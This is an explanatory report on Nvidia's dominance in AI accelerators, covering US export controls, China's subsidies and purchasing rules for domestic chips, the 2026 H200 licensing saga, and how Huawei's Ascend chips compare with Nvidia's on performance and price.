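# Chinese and Gulf alternatives to Nvidia's AI chips

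## What does Nvidia's dominance consist of, and what would an alternative have to replace?

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running artificial intelligence models. Nvidia, a company in Santa Clara, California, designs most of the world's accelerators, measured by computing power, and the US government controls their export. China is developing its own alternatives, along with the factories, memory and software they need. Gulf states, chiefly Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, are buying accelerators from Nvidia's rivals, most of which are also American.

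Nvidia designs its chips, but other companies, most of them in Asia, manufacture almost everything it sells. Nvidia also supplies the software that lets programs use the chips and the fast links that join many chips together. The extent to which another chip is an alternative to Nvidia's therefore depends on which of these parts it replaces.

### How an accelerator gets made

Blackwell, the generation that brought in most of Nvidia's accelerator revenue from the middle of 2025, began as a set of files describing the chip's physical layout. Such a design takes a year or longer, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), and companies like Nvidia and AMD employ tens of thousands of people. AMD is Nvidia's main American rival in selling accelerators to any buyer. Google and Amazon design accelerators mostly for their own data centres,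 with outside help. Broadcom does the physical design for Google's chip, the TPU, and places the manufacturing orders. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, lists Marvell and Alchip as partners on Amazon's Trainium. American companies dominate chip design and the software it depends on, so Washington can stop a chip at this step, before it is manufactured.

The files then go to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. The foundry for nearly every leading accelerator is TSMC in Taiwan, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) explains. TSMC prints circuits onto silicon discs called wafers and cuts them into rectangles called dies. The logic die does the arithmetic, and the number of transistors that fit on it depends on the process node, or generation of manufacturing technology. Companies name nodes in nanometres, although the figure no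 longer measures any one part of the chip. TSMC's process for Rubin, Nvidia's successor to Blackwell, packs about 224 million transistors into a square millimetre, roughly twice what SMIC, China's leading foundry, achieves in mass production. The finest nodes need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands makes, so the Netherlands can withhold them, just as Taiwan can withhold TSMC's chips.

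Yield, the share of dies on a wafer that work, falls quickly as dies get larger because a larger die is more likely to contain a flaw. If flaws occur at random with density D, a die of area A has no flaws with probability of about e^(−DA). At an illustrative density of one flaw per 1,000 square millimetres, 67% of dies measuring 400 square millimetres would work, but only 45% of dies twice that size. Lithography limits a single die to about 850 square millimetres, and Nvidia builds close to the limit. A less mature manufacturing process, which leaves more flaws, therefore reduces yield much more for accelerators than for small phone chips.

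The logic die sits idle when data reaches it too slowly. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) speeds up delivery by stacking memory dies and placing the stack beside the logic die. Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of it. HBM is the most expensive component of an accelerator, and Epoch AI judged that it was perhaps the tightest limit on world production in late 2025. The South Korean and US governments can each cut off part of the supply.

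In packaging, the logic dies and memory stacks are mounted on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon, which connects them through thousands of very short, densely packed copper wires. A Blackwell package holds two large logic dies and eight stacks of HBM. TSMC, which also makes the logic dies, does most of this packaging using a method it calls CoWoS, so memory from Korea travels to Taiwan for assembly. Taiwan can therefore in effect stop production of an accelerator at either stage.

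Most Blackwells are installed in the NVL72, a rack that holds 72 of them. Each chip can send 900 gigabytes a second to the others in its rack but, according to Epoch AI, only 100 out of the rack. Engineers therefore try to design software that keeps the heaviest traffic inside. A rack costs about $3 million, and companies such as Dell and Supermicro assemble and sell many of the servers. Server assembly is the easiest step to move to another country, but moving it offers little escape from American control because the servers contain the controlled chips.

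The last part of Nvidia's dominance is software. Programmers use Nvidia's chips through CUDA, a layer of tools and libraries with no exact equivalent elsewhere. Each rival has to supply its own version. Huawei, China's leading chip designer, released its version, CANN, in 2018. Much of CUDA's advantage comes from the leading AI companies, which push the hardware hard enough to expose its bottlenecks. Nvidia then fixes the software and adjusts the next chip. Rivals would find it harder to win those customers than to copy features of CUDA.

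### Training a model and running it

The same chip can be strong at one job and weak at another. Training processes huge amounts of data to set a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. It occupies thousands of chips for weeks, and arithmetic speed is typically the limit. Running the finished model, called inference, has two stages. The chip first reads the user's whole request at once, a stage called prefill, which is also mostly arithmetic. It then produces the answer one piece at a time, a stage called decode. Decode requires fetching the weights from memory repeatedly, so memory bandwidth matters more.

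Inference looks like the easier market for a rival to enter, because a buyer can adapt one finished model to a new chip, on a modest number of machines, without risking a training run on unfamiliar software. But Chen (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition*, described Nvidia's dominance as spreading from training deeper into inference. Five months later, in November 2026, The Information's *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers* reported that chips from smaller rivals, including AMD, were starting to win over customers. Both can be true, because the computing power that the industry adds each quarter has been doubling about every nine months, so a rival can gain customers while Nvidia's own sales keep rising.

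### How large Nvidia's share is

One Blackwell chip does the work of several older accelerators, so most estimates count H100-equivalents instead of chips. The unit is named after the Nvidia chip that was most widely used in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database calculates it by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

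By that measure, Nvidia accounted for over 66% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, although it had sold only about half of the chips. This figure, from Epoch AI as of November 2026, covers only the largest designers, which raises Nvidia's share slightly. For most of the underlying estimates, the high end of the uncertainty range is about twice the low end. Nvidia's share of new shipments was similar. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts Nvidia at 2.96 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, or 65.5% of the total for the five designers it ranks. Google had 976,000, or about 22%, while AMD and Amazon had about 5% each and Huawei had 3%.

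Google has probably gained share since then. Josh You found in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, worth 2 million H100-equivalents and double the previous quarter. Nvidia is also growing fast. Epoch AI expects it to ship 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than Epoch AI's May figure of roughly 20 million for the entire world's computing power. That forecast converts chips by total processing performance, the measure used in US export rules, rather than by 8-bit speed, so it isn't directly comparable with Google's quarterly figure. The end-of-2025 shares remain the best like-for-like comparison.

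China is the main exception to Nvidia's lead. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in an interview reported in June 2026 that the company had about 95% of the Chinese market before the export controls. The brokerage Bernstein estimated its share at about 40% for 2025 and predicted about 8% for 2026, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). The effect on Nvidia's worldwide share is limited because China accounts for only about 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022, including the chips it makes itself, compared with 72% for the United States, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page.

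All these figures are based on chip specifications, and H100-equivalents leave out memory, networking and software. Nvidia's H200 differs from the H100 mainly in having 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, yet the two count as about the same. Similarly, 72 chips in one fast rack count the same as 72 chips with slow connections. Epoch AI notes that changing the inference software can alter the speed of identical hardware more than tenfold. The conversion is most accurate for training, where arithmetic usually limits speed, but can be far off for inference. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found that the capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6-fold over a period in which 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. H100-equivalents would understate how well a Chinese chip with good memory and weak arithmetic performs in some kinds of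 daily use, and overstate the performance of one with immature software.

### How US export controls work

An export control forbids sending certain goods or technology to certain countries or users without a government licence. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces these rules. It can restrict a type of product, a destination, a use, or a named company, as it did with Huawei in 2019. BIS can control products made abroad largely through the foreign direct product rule. The rule applies to a product that comes directly from specified American technology or software, or from a plant whose essential equipment does, if the product is going to a destination or company that the rule covers. Because TSMC's factories depend on American tools, an accelerator that a Chinese company designs and TSMC makes in Taiwan can need a US licence,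 even though neither company is American and the chip never passes through the United States. For some equipment, the United States also relies on allies' own controls, such as the Dutch government's licensing of ASML's exports.

BIS broadly restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800, versions of its leading chips that complied with the limits, and BIS banned those in October 2023. Nvidia sold a much weaker chip, the H20, from February 2024 until April 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the chips Nvidia made for China accounted for around 15% of its sales while they were legal. In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to HBM, which affected Chinese chip designers rather than Chinese buyers of Nvidia chips. Washington partly loosened the rules later in 2025, then allowed H200 sales to China on certain conditions, including that they not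 reduce the chipmaking capacity available to American customers. The latest rule, in force since 19 November 2026, extends licensing to data centres abroad that rent substantial computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

### A second seller or a second supply chain

"Alternative to Nvidia" can mean an alternative designer or a separate supply chain. An alternative designer designs its own accelerators but may use the same foundry and memory makers as Nvidia. A separate supply chain covers design, manufacture, memory and software without depending on the United States or its allies.

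| Step | Nvidia | AMD, Google or Amazon | Chinese suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia | The company itself, sometimes with partners such as Broadcom | Huawei, Cambricon and others |
| Logic die | TSMC | TSMC | SMIC |
| Lithography | ASML's EUV machines | ASML's EUV machines | Mostly ASML's older machines |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | The same companies | CXMT, XMC |
| Packaging | TSMC | TSMC | Chinese packaging firms |
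| Software | CUDA | Each designer's own | CANN, for Huawei |

A rival chip designer gives buyers another supplier to bargain with, which is valuable at Nvidia's prices. Epoch AI estimates that a Blackwell B200 costs about $6,400 to produce, and Huang said in 2024 that it would sell for $30,000 to $40,000. A rival can charge less and still make money, but it can't as easily add to the world's supply of chips, because it relies on the same TSMC wafers, packaging lines and HBM. In Epoch AI's model, Nvidia takes 52% of all HBM in 2026. When memory is short, an extra AMD chip may mean one fewer from another company, and part of Nvidia's dominance is its priority access to that memory.

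A second American seller also doesn't weaken Washington's control. A Saudi company that buys from AMD instead of Nvidia still needs American permission, and the chip still comes from Taiwan. Most Gulf purchases of Nvidia alternatives are of this kind. They can protect the buyer from Nvidia's prices and delivery times, but not from BIS refusing to allow the export.

China's programme aims to build a separate supply chain, which would remove the points where the United States can block access. Epoch AI's overview describes Huawei's Ascend accelerators as coming from a separate manufacturing chain, but a teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip in 2025, found logic dies from TSMC and HBM from the Korean makers. Huawei had replaced Nvidia as the designer but still depended on much of Nvidia's supply chain, through stockpiles and smuggling. Its newer chips rely far more on SMIC and Chinese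 memory, but the quantities are still small. Epoch AI expects Huawei's entire 2026 output to provide less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's.

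## How is China paying for domestic chips and making companies buy them?

The Chinese government invests in companies that make domestic accelerators and restricts the foreign chips that customers could buy instead. Investment alone would leave the new chips with too few of the demanding customers who help a designer improve its software, because until recently those customers preferred Nvidia.

### State investment

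The biggest pool of money is the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, which buys shares in chip companies. Its first phase raised 138.7 billion yuan in 2014 and its second about 204 billion in 2019. Much of that went into factories, including those of SMIC and the memory maker YMTC. The government set up the third phase in May 2024 with 344 billion yuan, or about $47.5 billion, slightly more than the first two phases together. The finance ministry is the largest shareholder, and six state banks pledged about a third of the capital.

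Analysts expected Big Fund III to concentrate on the parts of the supply chain that export controls hurt most, such as chipmaking equipment, materials and advanced memory. At the end of 2024, the fund committed 164 billion yuan to two sub-funds that choose the investments. In January 2025, it backed a separate fund of about 60 billion yuan for the AI industry.

Shareholders have committed to pay in the 344 billion yuan over years, and the fund can run until 2039, so annual spending is much smaller. The whole sum equals about half of Nvidia's revenue in the three months to July 2026, which was $96.2 billion according to Huxiu's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026), an article on the shortage of Huawei's AI chips. The fund's size is also a poor guide to results. In 2022 China's anti-corruption agency began investigating the head of the Big Fund and several other executives.

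In December 2025 the government also launched a venture capital fund that it hopes will attract about 1 trillion yuan over 20 years for young technology companies of many kinds, including chipmakers. Bloomberg reported that month that officials were considering another 200 billion to 500 billion yuan ($28 billion to $70 billion) in subsidies and financing for chips alone. The upper figure would exceed Big Fund III, but the wide range suggests that officials were far from a decision.

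Local governments subsidise companies that use domestic chips. Beijing's city government said in April 2024 that it would pay part of the cost when companies bought domestic AI chips, and set a target of complete self-reliance in AI computing hardware by 2027. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, which have cheap power and many data centres, had cut electricity bills by up to half for large data centres running on domestic chips. Data centres that used Nvidia's chips didn't qualify. The discount offsets the higher power use of Chinese chips, which needed about 30% to 50% more electricity than Nvidia's H20 to produce the same output. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had complained to regulators about the extra cost.

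### Stock listings

Private investors have also supplied money, with some help from the securities regulator. In June 2025 the regulator reopened Shanghai's STAR Market, an exchange for technology companies, to firms that had not yet made a profit. Moore Threads, a chip designer whose founder used to run Nvidia's business in China, listed there less than six months later. Three competitors followed within about five weeks.

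| Company | Exchange | First day of trading | Amount raised | Rise on first day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore Threads | Shanghai | 5 December 2025 | 8 billion yuan (about $1.1 billion) | 425% |
| MetaX | Shanghai | 17 December 2025 | 4.2 billion yuan (about $600 million) | About 690% |
| Biren | Hong Kong | 2 January 2026 | HK$5.6 billion (about $720 million) | 76% |
| Iluvatar CoreX | Hong Kong | 8 January 2026 | HK$3.7 billion (about $475 million) | 8% |

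Moore Threads' listing raised about 18 times its 2024 revenue of 438 million yuan. Investors were betting that Nvidia would stay out of China, and government policy made that more likely.

The four listings raised about $2.9 billion in total, which is small compared with the Big Fund, and the money is used for different things. The companies spend most of it on the next generation of chips and the software to run them, which doesn't add to the manufacturing capacity they share.

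### Rules on what buyers may use

China has published few of its rules against foreign AI chips. Officials usually give companies private guidance, and outsiders learn of it from news reports citing unnamed sources, so the exact scope of the rules is uncertain.

In September 2025, China's internet regulator told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, according to the Financial Times. Reuters reported in November 2025 that data centres with any state funding had to use domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any installed foreign chips or cancel their orders, while officials would judge more advanced projects one by one. Reuters found that AI data-centre projects in China had drawn more than $100 billion in state funding since 2021, so the rule covers a lot of construction.

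The next month the Financial Times reported that the government had added AI chips from Huawei and Cambricon, another leading Chinese designer, to a list of approved domestic products. Government agencies and state-owned companies use the list to guide their purchases. Reuters then reported that chipmakers seeking permission to add capacity had to show that at least half of their new equipment would be Chinese.

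The procurement list and the data-centre rule mainly affect the state and the projects it funds. But the largest buyers of accelerators are private internet companies building data centres with their own money. The government relies on import approvals to control what they buy.

### The H200 as a test

Until the end of 2025, China gave up relatively little by turning away Nvidia's chips, because the United States allowed only weakened versions. It would give up more by refusing the H200, which was better than anything a Chinese company could supply in quantity and which Chinese developers wanted.

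The United States gave permission first. Jensen Huang met Donald Trump on 3 December 2025 to discuss export controls, and reporters asked Huang whether Beijing would accept the H200 if Washington released it. "We don't know. We have no clue," he replied, according to the Taipei Times (2025). Later that month Trump said that Nvidia could sell the chip to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25% of the proceeds. In January 2026 BIS began to review licence applications case by case for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, the government collected the money through a 25% import tariff, which Nvidia paid when the chips entered the United States on their way from Taiwan to China.

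On 24 February, a Commerce Department official told a House committee that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By May, Washington had approved about ten buyers, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and JD.com. Each purchase also needed approval from China's main planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, which withheld it.

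Beijing eased its position in July, when officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI developer DeepSeek that they could apply for limited numbers of Nvidia chips. Feng (2026) reported in *Game-changer?* that the companies would have to explain why a Chinese chip wouldn't do. The chips were for training, and officials wanted companies to use Chinese processors first for inference. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips. Deliveries were still tiny in mid-July. Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* that Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, called the quantity "trivial" at that time.

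The first sizeable deliveries came in August, when ByteDance and Tencent each received roughly 10,000 Nvidia H200 chips. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports, citing the Financial Times, that the US allows each company up to 100,000. For ten companies, that would total up to a million chips, at least five times what Beijing was reportedly prepared to approve. Chinese regulators also wanted buyers to keep most of their allowance in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run that many chips.

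By early November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report based on two people familiar with the matter. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, and small quantities had arrived through intermediaries.

Nvidia's accounts imply that it hadn't yet booked most of the Hong Kong stockpile as sold. In the quarter to 26 July, H200 shipments to China brought in less than 1% of its $89 billion in data-centre revenue. In the quarter to 25 October, it sold $2.4 billion of licensed products from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. Even if all of this China and Hopper revenue had paid for chips in Hong Kong, it would come to about $5,500 for each of the 600,000, a small fraction of the price of an H200.

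On 17 November, Colette Kress, who had become interim chief executive when Huang resigned, told analysts that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China. She gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) noted that the company also left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its forecast for the next quarter.

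Chinese import restrictions may be one reason Nvidia stopped selling H200s to China. In a filing for the quarter to July, Nvidia blamed them for its failure to sell all the H200s that its licences covered, and it took a $0.4 billion charge on the chip in the first half of its financial year. But the restrictions explain low sales better than a complete stop, because sales had just risen to their highest level under the licences. American politics may have mattered more, though the evidence doesn't establish who ended the trade. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that Washington issued new export rules the day before the halt, and that Nvidia announced a board committee on national security and export controls the day it stopped sales. Harvey Jones, the company's new chair, spoke of national security "making major changes in our marketplace",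 according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

Huang's return as chief executive on 23 November doesn't appear to have reversed the decision. He defended licensed sales to China in remarks prepared for a congressional interview on 1 December, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). There was no public sign in the first days of December that shipments had restarted.

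The episode suggests that Beijing is rationing Nvidia's chips. If it only wanted the most computing power as soon as possible, it would have let the 600,000 chips in, and if it were determined to exclude Nvidia, it would have approved none. Officials made an exception for training, for which the domestic replacement wasn't ready. Huawei's Ascend 950DT, designed mainly for training, was still in testing as a supernode (many chips joined by very fast links) in October. Huawei expected to supply it in volume from the end of 2026 or early 2027.

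Beijing may have been reserving customers for Chinese chipmakers, or it may have feared relying on a supply that Washington could cut off again. This pattern fits both motives equally well. The November halt, whatever caused it, strengthens the argument against relying on U.S. supply, because a Chinese company that had planned around the H200 lost its supplier without an explanation. If Beijing mainly wants to protect Chinese chipmakers, approvals for foreign training chips should become rarer once the 950DT is available in quantity.

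### Who now holds the Chinese market

Estimates from two research firms show Nvidia quickly losing market share in China. Bernstein, which counts AI chips, estimated that Nvidia had 40% of the market in 2025 and Huawei had roughly the same share. It expected Huawei to have about 50% and Nvidia about 8% in 2026, according to ABC News. TrendForce, based in Taipei, counts AI servers and groups the suppliers differently, according to *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (Deng, 2026).

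| TrendForce's share of China's AI server market | 2025 | 2026 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese chip suppliers, led by Huawei and Cambricon | 46% | 56% |
| Chips that Chinese internet companies design for themselves | 20% | 23% |
| Nvidia, AMD and other foreign suppliers | 34% | 21% |

Bernstein's and TrendForce's estimates differ by more than rounding can explain. For 2025, Bernstein gives Nvidia alone a larger share than TrendForce gives all foreign suppliers combined. For 2026, TrendForce gives foreign suppliers more than twice the share that Bernstein gives Nvidia. The firms use different units, which explains some of the gap, and smuggled chips are hard to count. Both 2026 figures are forecasts made in June, before the H200 deliveries of the summer and autumn. The estimates support the claim that Chinese suppliers now lead, but they don't show how large the lead is.

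Huxiu reported in October that Xu Zhijun, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, had said Nvidia's share in China was hard to measure but that, based on the data Huawei could gather, Ascend had probably passed it. He gave no percentage or method. His claim agrees with Bernstein's forecast, so it is probably right, but it adds little evidence. Huang's statement that Nvidia's share had fallen to zero also calls for caution, because he was campaigning for permission to sell more, and Nvidia went on to sell $2.4 billion of Hopper products to China in a single quarter.

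Chinese buyers can still be short of chips when domestic chipmakers' share rises, because excluding a competitor raises the share of everyone who remains, even if they make no more than before. Xu said in the same remarks that Ascend was still far from meeting domestic demand.

### What buyers lose, and how they respond

The policy hurts Chinese AI companies most when they train models. The H200 is old by Nvidia's standards, but according to AsiaOne, Chinese alternatives have yet to match its capabilities, especially when developers use it with Nvidia's software. A company that can't get enough H200s must train on fewer or weaker chips, or delay. The uncertainty also hurts, because developers plan training runs, data centres and engineering work months ahead, and they can't tell from the approval of one batch of 10,000 chips whether the next will be approved.

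Prices give a rough measure of how much buyers value the missing chips. At the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. The asking price for servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which American rules forbid sellers to send to China, was more than 20 million yuan. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) reports a completed purchase, in which a university bought two H200 cards for 437,350 yuan each, or more than $60,000, according to a procurement result from 21 October.

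Domestic chips have also become more expensive. Reuters reported in September, according to Huxiu, that quotes for a card with the Ascend 950DT had risen by 20% to 50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan. The 950PR, which Huawei aims mainly at inference, had risen from about 60,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 80,000. More expensive high-bandwidth memory is pushing up these prices, so Huawei doesn't keep all of the increase. But buyers could have refused it more easily if they had freer access to Nvidia's chips.

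Switching to domestic chips takes engineers' time as well as money. Teams have to adapt models, find new faults and tune performance again on unfamiliar hardware. In September DeepSeek released software that lets developers use the same programming interface on Nvidia and Ascend chips for some basic operations. This reduces rewriting, but developers still have to test and optimise each model. Forced purchases can have a lasting effect partly because a company that has already done this work needs less of it to put its next Ascend order into service. Nvidia warned investors in August that its exclusion was helping competitors gain customers and developers.

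Companies have resisted mostly by ordering Nvidia chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a graphics card for professional workstations that is weak enough to comply with American rules. At about $11,400 each, the cards would cost over $35 billion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026), a Reuters report. Chinese customers ordered more than six million in total, but one source said Nvidia could make at most three million for the whole world in 2027.

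The orders show a strong preference for Nvidia, even for a product it didn't design for large data centres. They probably overstate how much companies would buy, since customers who expect to receive only a fraction of an order have a reason to ask for more. Nvidia told partners in October that they might get 5% to 10% of what they had requested. A month later, Tom's Hardware relayed a report that the figure was about 1% (*Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order*). With so few cards available, Beijing may never have to decide whether to let in millions of them.

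The big companies are also buying from several domestic suppliers so that they don't replace dependence on Nvidia with dependence on Huawei. Reuters reported in September that Iluvatar CoreX had doubled its 2026 shipments to ByteDance to 100,000 processors and given up some it had meant to use itself. That is about ten times the number of Nvidia H200s ByteDance had received by August. Other companies design their own chips, which TrendForce expects to supply nearly a quarter of China's AI servers in 2026. These companies meet the demand for domestic technology and control the design, but they still have to find a foundry with the capacity to make their chips.

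## How do Chinese accelerators compare with Nvidia's?

The Ascend 950DT, Huawei's most capable accelerator of 2026, does about half as much 8-bit arithmetic per second as the Nvidia H100, which began shipping in 2022. Its memory is about as fast as the H100's. Chinese chips therefore come closer to Nvidia's in work limited by memory speed than in work limited by arithmetic, and Huawei has designed its newest products around this difference.

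Chip designers quote arithmetic speed at a stated precision in petaflops (PFLOPS), each equal to a thousand trillion operations a second. FP16, FP8 and FP4 are number formats that use 16, 8 and 4 bits. With shorter numbers, a chip can do more operations and fetch less data, but calculations lose some accuracy. Developers use 4-bit numbers mainly to run finished models and still do most training with 8 or 16 bits, so a chip's FP4 speed tends to overstate how useful it is for training.

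### Huawei's Ascend line

The Ascend 910C combines two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each. Huawei's rotating chairman Xu (2025) said in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* that 384 of these chips together reach up to 300 PFLOPS. That is about 0.78 PFLOPS per chip at 16 bits, or roughly four-fifths of an H100's speed. The H100's lead is larger on models that use FP8, which the 910C doesn't natively support.

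For the 950 series, Huawei shrank the two dies to about 400 square millimetres each. Epoch AI thinks this was probably to improve yield, because Huawei now relies much more on SMIC, whose process is less mature than TSMC's. If 70% of SMIC's phone dies measuring 137 square millimetres worked, the same defect density would leave about 18% of dies working at 665 square millimetres and 35% at 400. Huawei made up for the lost area partly by adding support for FP8 and FP4.

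The 950 is also easier to program. Earlier Ascend chips applied one instruction to a whole block of numbers at a time, which is efficient but awkward when the data is scattered. The 950 adds hardware for running many small threads in parallel, the model CUDA is based on. Huawei used some die area for this hardware even though it was making the dies smaller.

In his 2025 roadmap, Xu promised a new generation every year, each with twice the computing power of the last. Huawei revised the roadmap in September 2026, splitting the 960 into two chips and changing the figures for later ones, as ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти выйдут в начале 2027* (2026) reports. The table compares the revised plans with Nvidia's chips.

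| Chip | Maker of the logic dies | Date | FP8 (PFLOPS) | FP4 (PFLOPS) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | Largely TSMC | 2025 | None | None | 128 | 3.2 |
| Ascend 950PR | SMIC | Early 2026 | 1 | 2 | 128 | 1.6 |
| Ascend 950DT | SMIC | Late 2026 | 1 | 2 | 144 | 4 |
| Ascend 960DT | SMIC | Early 2027, planned | 2 | 4 | 288 | 9.6 |
| Ascend 960PR | SMIC | Third quarter of 2027, planned | 2 | 8 | 192 | 2.4 |
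| Ascend 970 | SMIC | 2028, planned | 3.6 | 14 | 288 | 14.4 |
| Ascend 980 | SMIC | 2029, planned | 7.2 | 28 | 384 | 38.4 |
| Nvidia H100 | TSMC | 2022 | 2 | None | 80 | 3.4 |
| Nvidia B300 | TSMC | 2025 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 288 | 8 |
| Nvidia Rubin | TSMC | 2026 | About 17 | About 35 | 288 | 22 |

Huawei's revised roadmap favours 4-bit arithmetic. Xu had planned 8 PFLOPS at FP4 and 4 at FP8 for the Ascend 970, but the new figures are 14 and 3.6. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* that the 960PR's FP4 speed is double what Huawei had led people to expect. These gains will help companies that run models in 4-bit form but do little for those that train in 8-bit. The figures are still only planned, and Peddie (2026) cautions in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that some of the numbers need a datasheet to support them.

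### Why the 950 comes in two versions

Huawei's 950PR and 950DT use the same logic die but different memory. Huawei intends the PR for prefill (reading the user's request) and for the recommendation systems that shops and social networks run. It intends the DT for decode (writing the answer) and for training.

For each piece of text, or token, a chip does about two operations with every weight it uses, a multiplication and an addition. A 4-bit weight takes up half a byte, so each token requires about four operations per byte fetched. The 950PR can do 2 PFLOPS while fetching 1.6 terabytes a second, or 1,250 operations per byte, so it needs to process about 310 tokens together to keep its arithmetic units busy. Prefill easily provides that many, because the whole request is available at once and a long document has many thousands of tokens.

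In decode, the chip generates each user's answer one token at a time. It can serve many users together and share each read of the weights among them, but it must also read a separate record of each conversation, called the KV cache. Much of its arithmetic capacity therefore sits idle while data arrives. With 4 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth, the 950DT needs only 500 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy, or about 125 tokens at once. The B300 needs about 420 tokens by the same measure, so decode leaves more of its extra arithmetic capacity idle.

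Supply mattered at least as much as efficiency. Huawei describes the PR's memory as a low-cost HBM that it designed itself. Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, the memory used in phones and laptops, because a purported photograph shows memory modules too far from the logic dies for HBM. At the start of 2026, the Chinese memory maker CXMT could produce large quantities of LPDDR but very little HBM. Using the cheaper memory for prefill let Huawei start selling the 950 early in the year and save scarce HBM for work that benefits from it.

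Going by the autumn price quotes, the PR costs about a third as much as the DT and has the same arithmetic throughput. But a company that uses both has to send the KV cache from one chip to the other whenever the model finishes processing a prompt and starts generating the answer. It also has to guess how many of each to buy, and some will sit idle if its users start sending longer requests or asking for longer answers. A data centre with only B300s can use any chip for either job.

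The closest Nvidia product to the 950PR is the RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell, a workstation card that also offers 2 PFLOPS at FP4 and 1.6 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth. The 950DT is the version to compare with Nvidia's data-centre chips.

### What a dollar buys

Epoch AI compared the 950DT with the B300 on the assumption that they cost about $20,000 and $40,000. Neither is an official price.

| | Nvidia B300 | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia's advantage |
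|---|---|---|---|
| FP4 arithmetic | 13.5 PFLOPS | 2 PFLOPS | 6.75 times |
| Assumed price | $40,000 | $20,000 | |
| FP4 arithmetic per dollar | 0.34 trillion operations a second | 0.10 trillion | 3.4 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 8 TB/s | 4 TB/s | 2 times |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar | 0.2 GB/s | 0.2 GB/s | None |

For a company that mainly runs decode and has enough power and floor space, the most useful measure is bandwidth per dollar, on which the chips are equal. For prefill, arithmetic per dollar is a better guide, and Nvidia is clearly ahead. Arithmetic also determines most of the cost of training, but FP8 is the more relevant precision there. At FP8, the B300 is 4.5 times as fast as the 950DT and provides a little over twice as much arithmetic per dollar. The performance gap before adjusting for price matters most when something other than money is scarce, such as electricity, factory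 capacity or engineers who can keep a large cluster working.

Huawei has since raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). If the chip cost $20,000 before the increase, it would now cost $32,000, roughly in line with the quotes of more than 250,000 yuan that buyers received in September. At $32,000, Nvidia's advantage in FP4 arithmetic per dollar would grow to 5.4 times, and the B300 would offer 1.6 times as much bandwidth per dollar, where the two chips had been tied.

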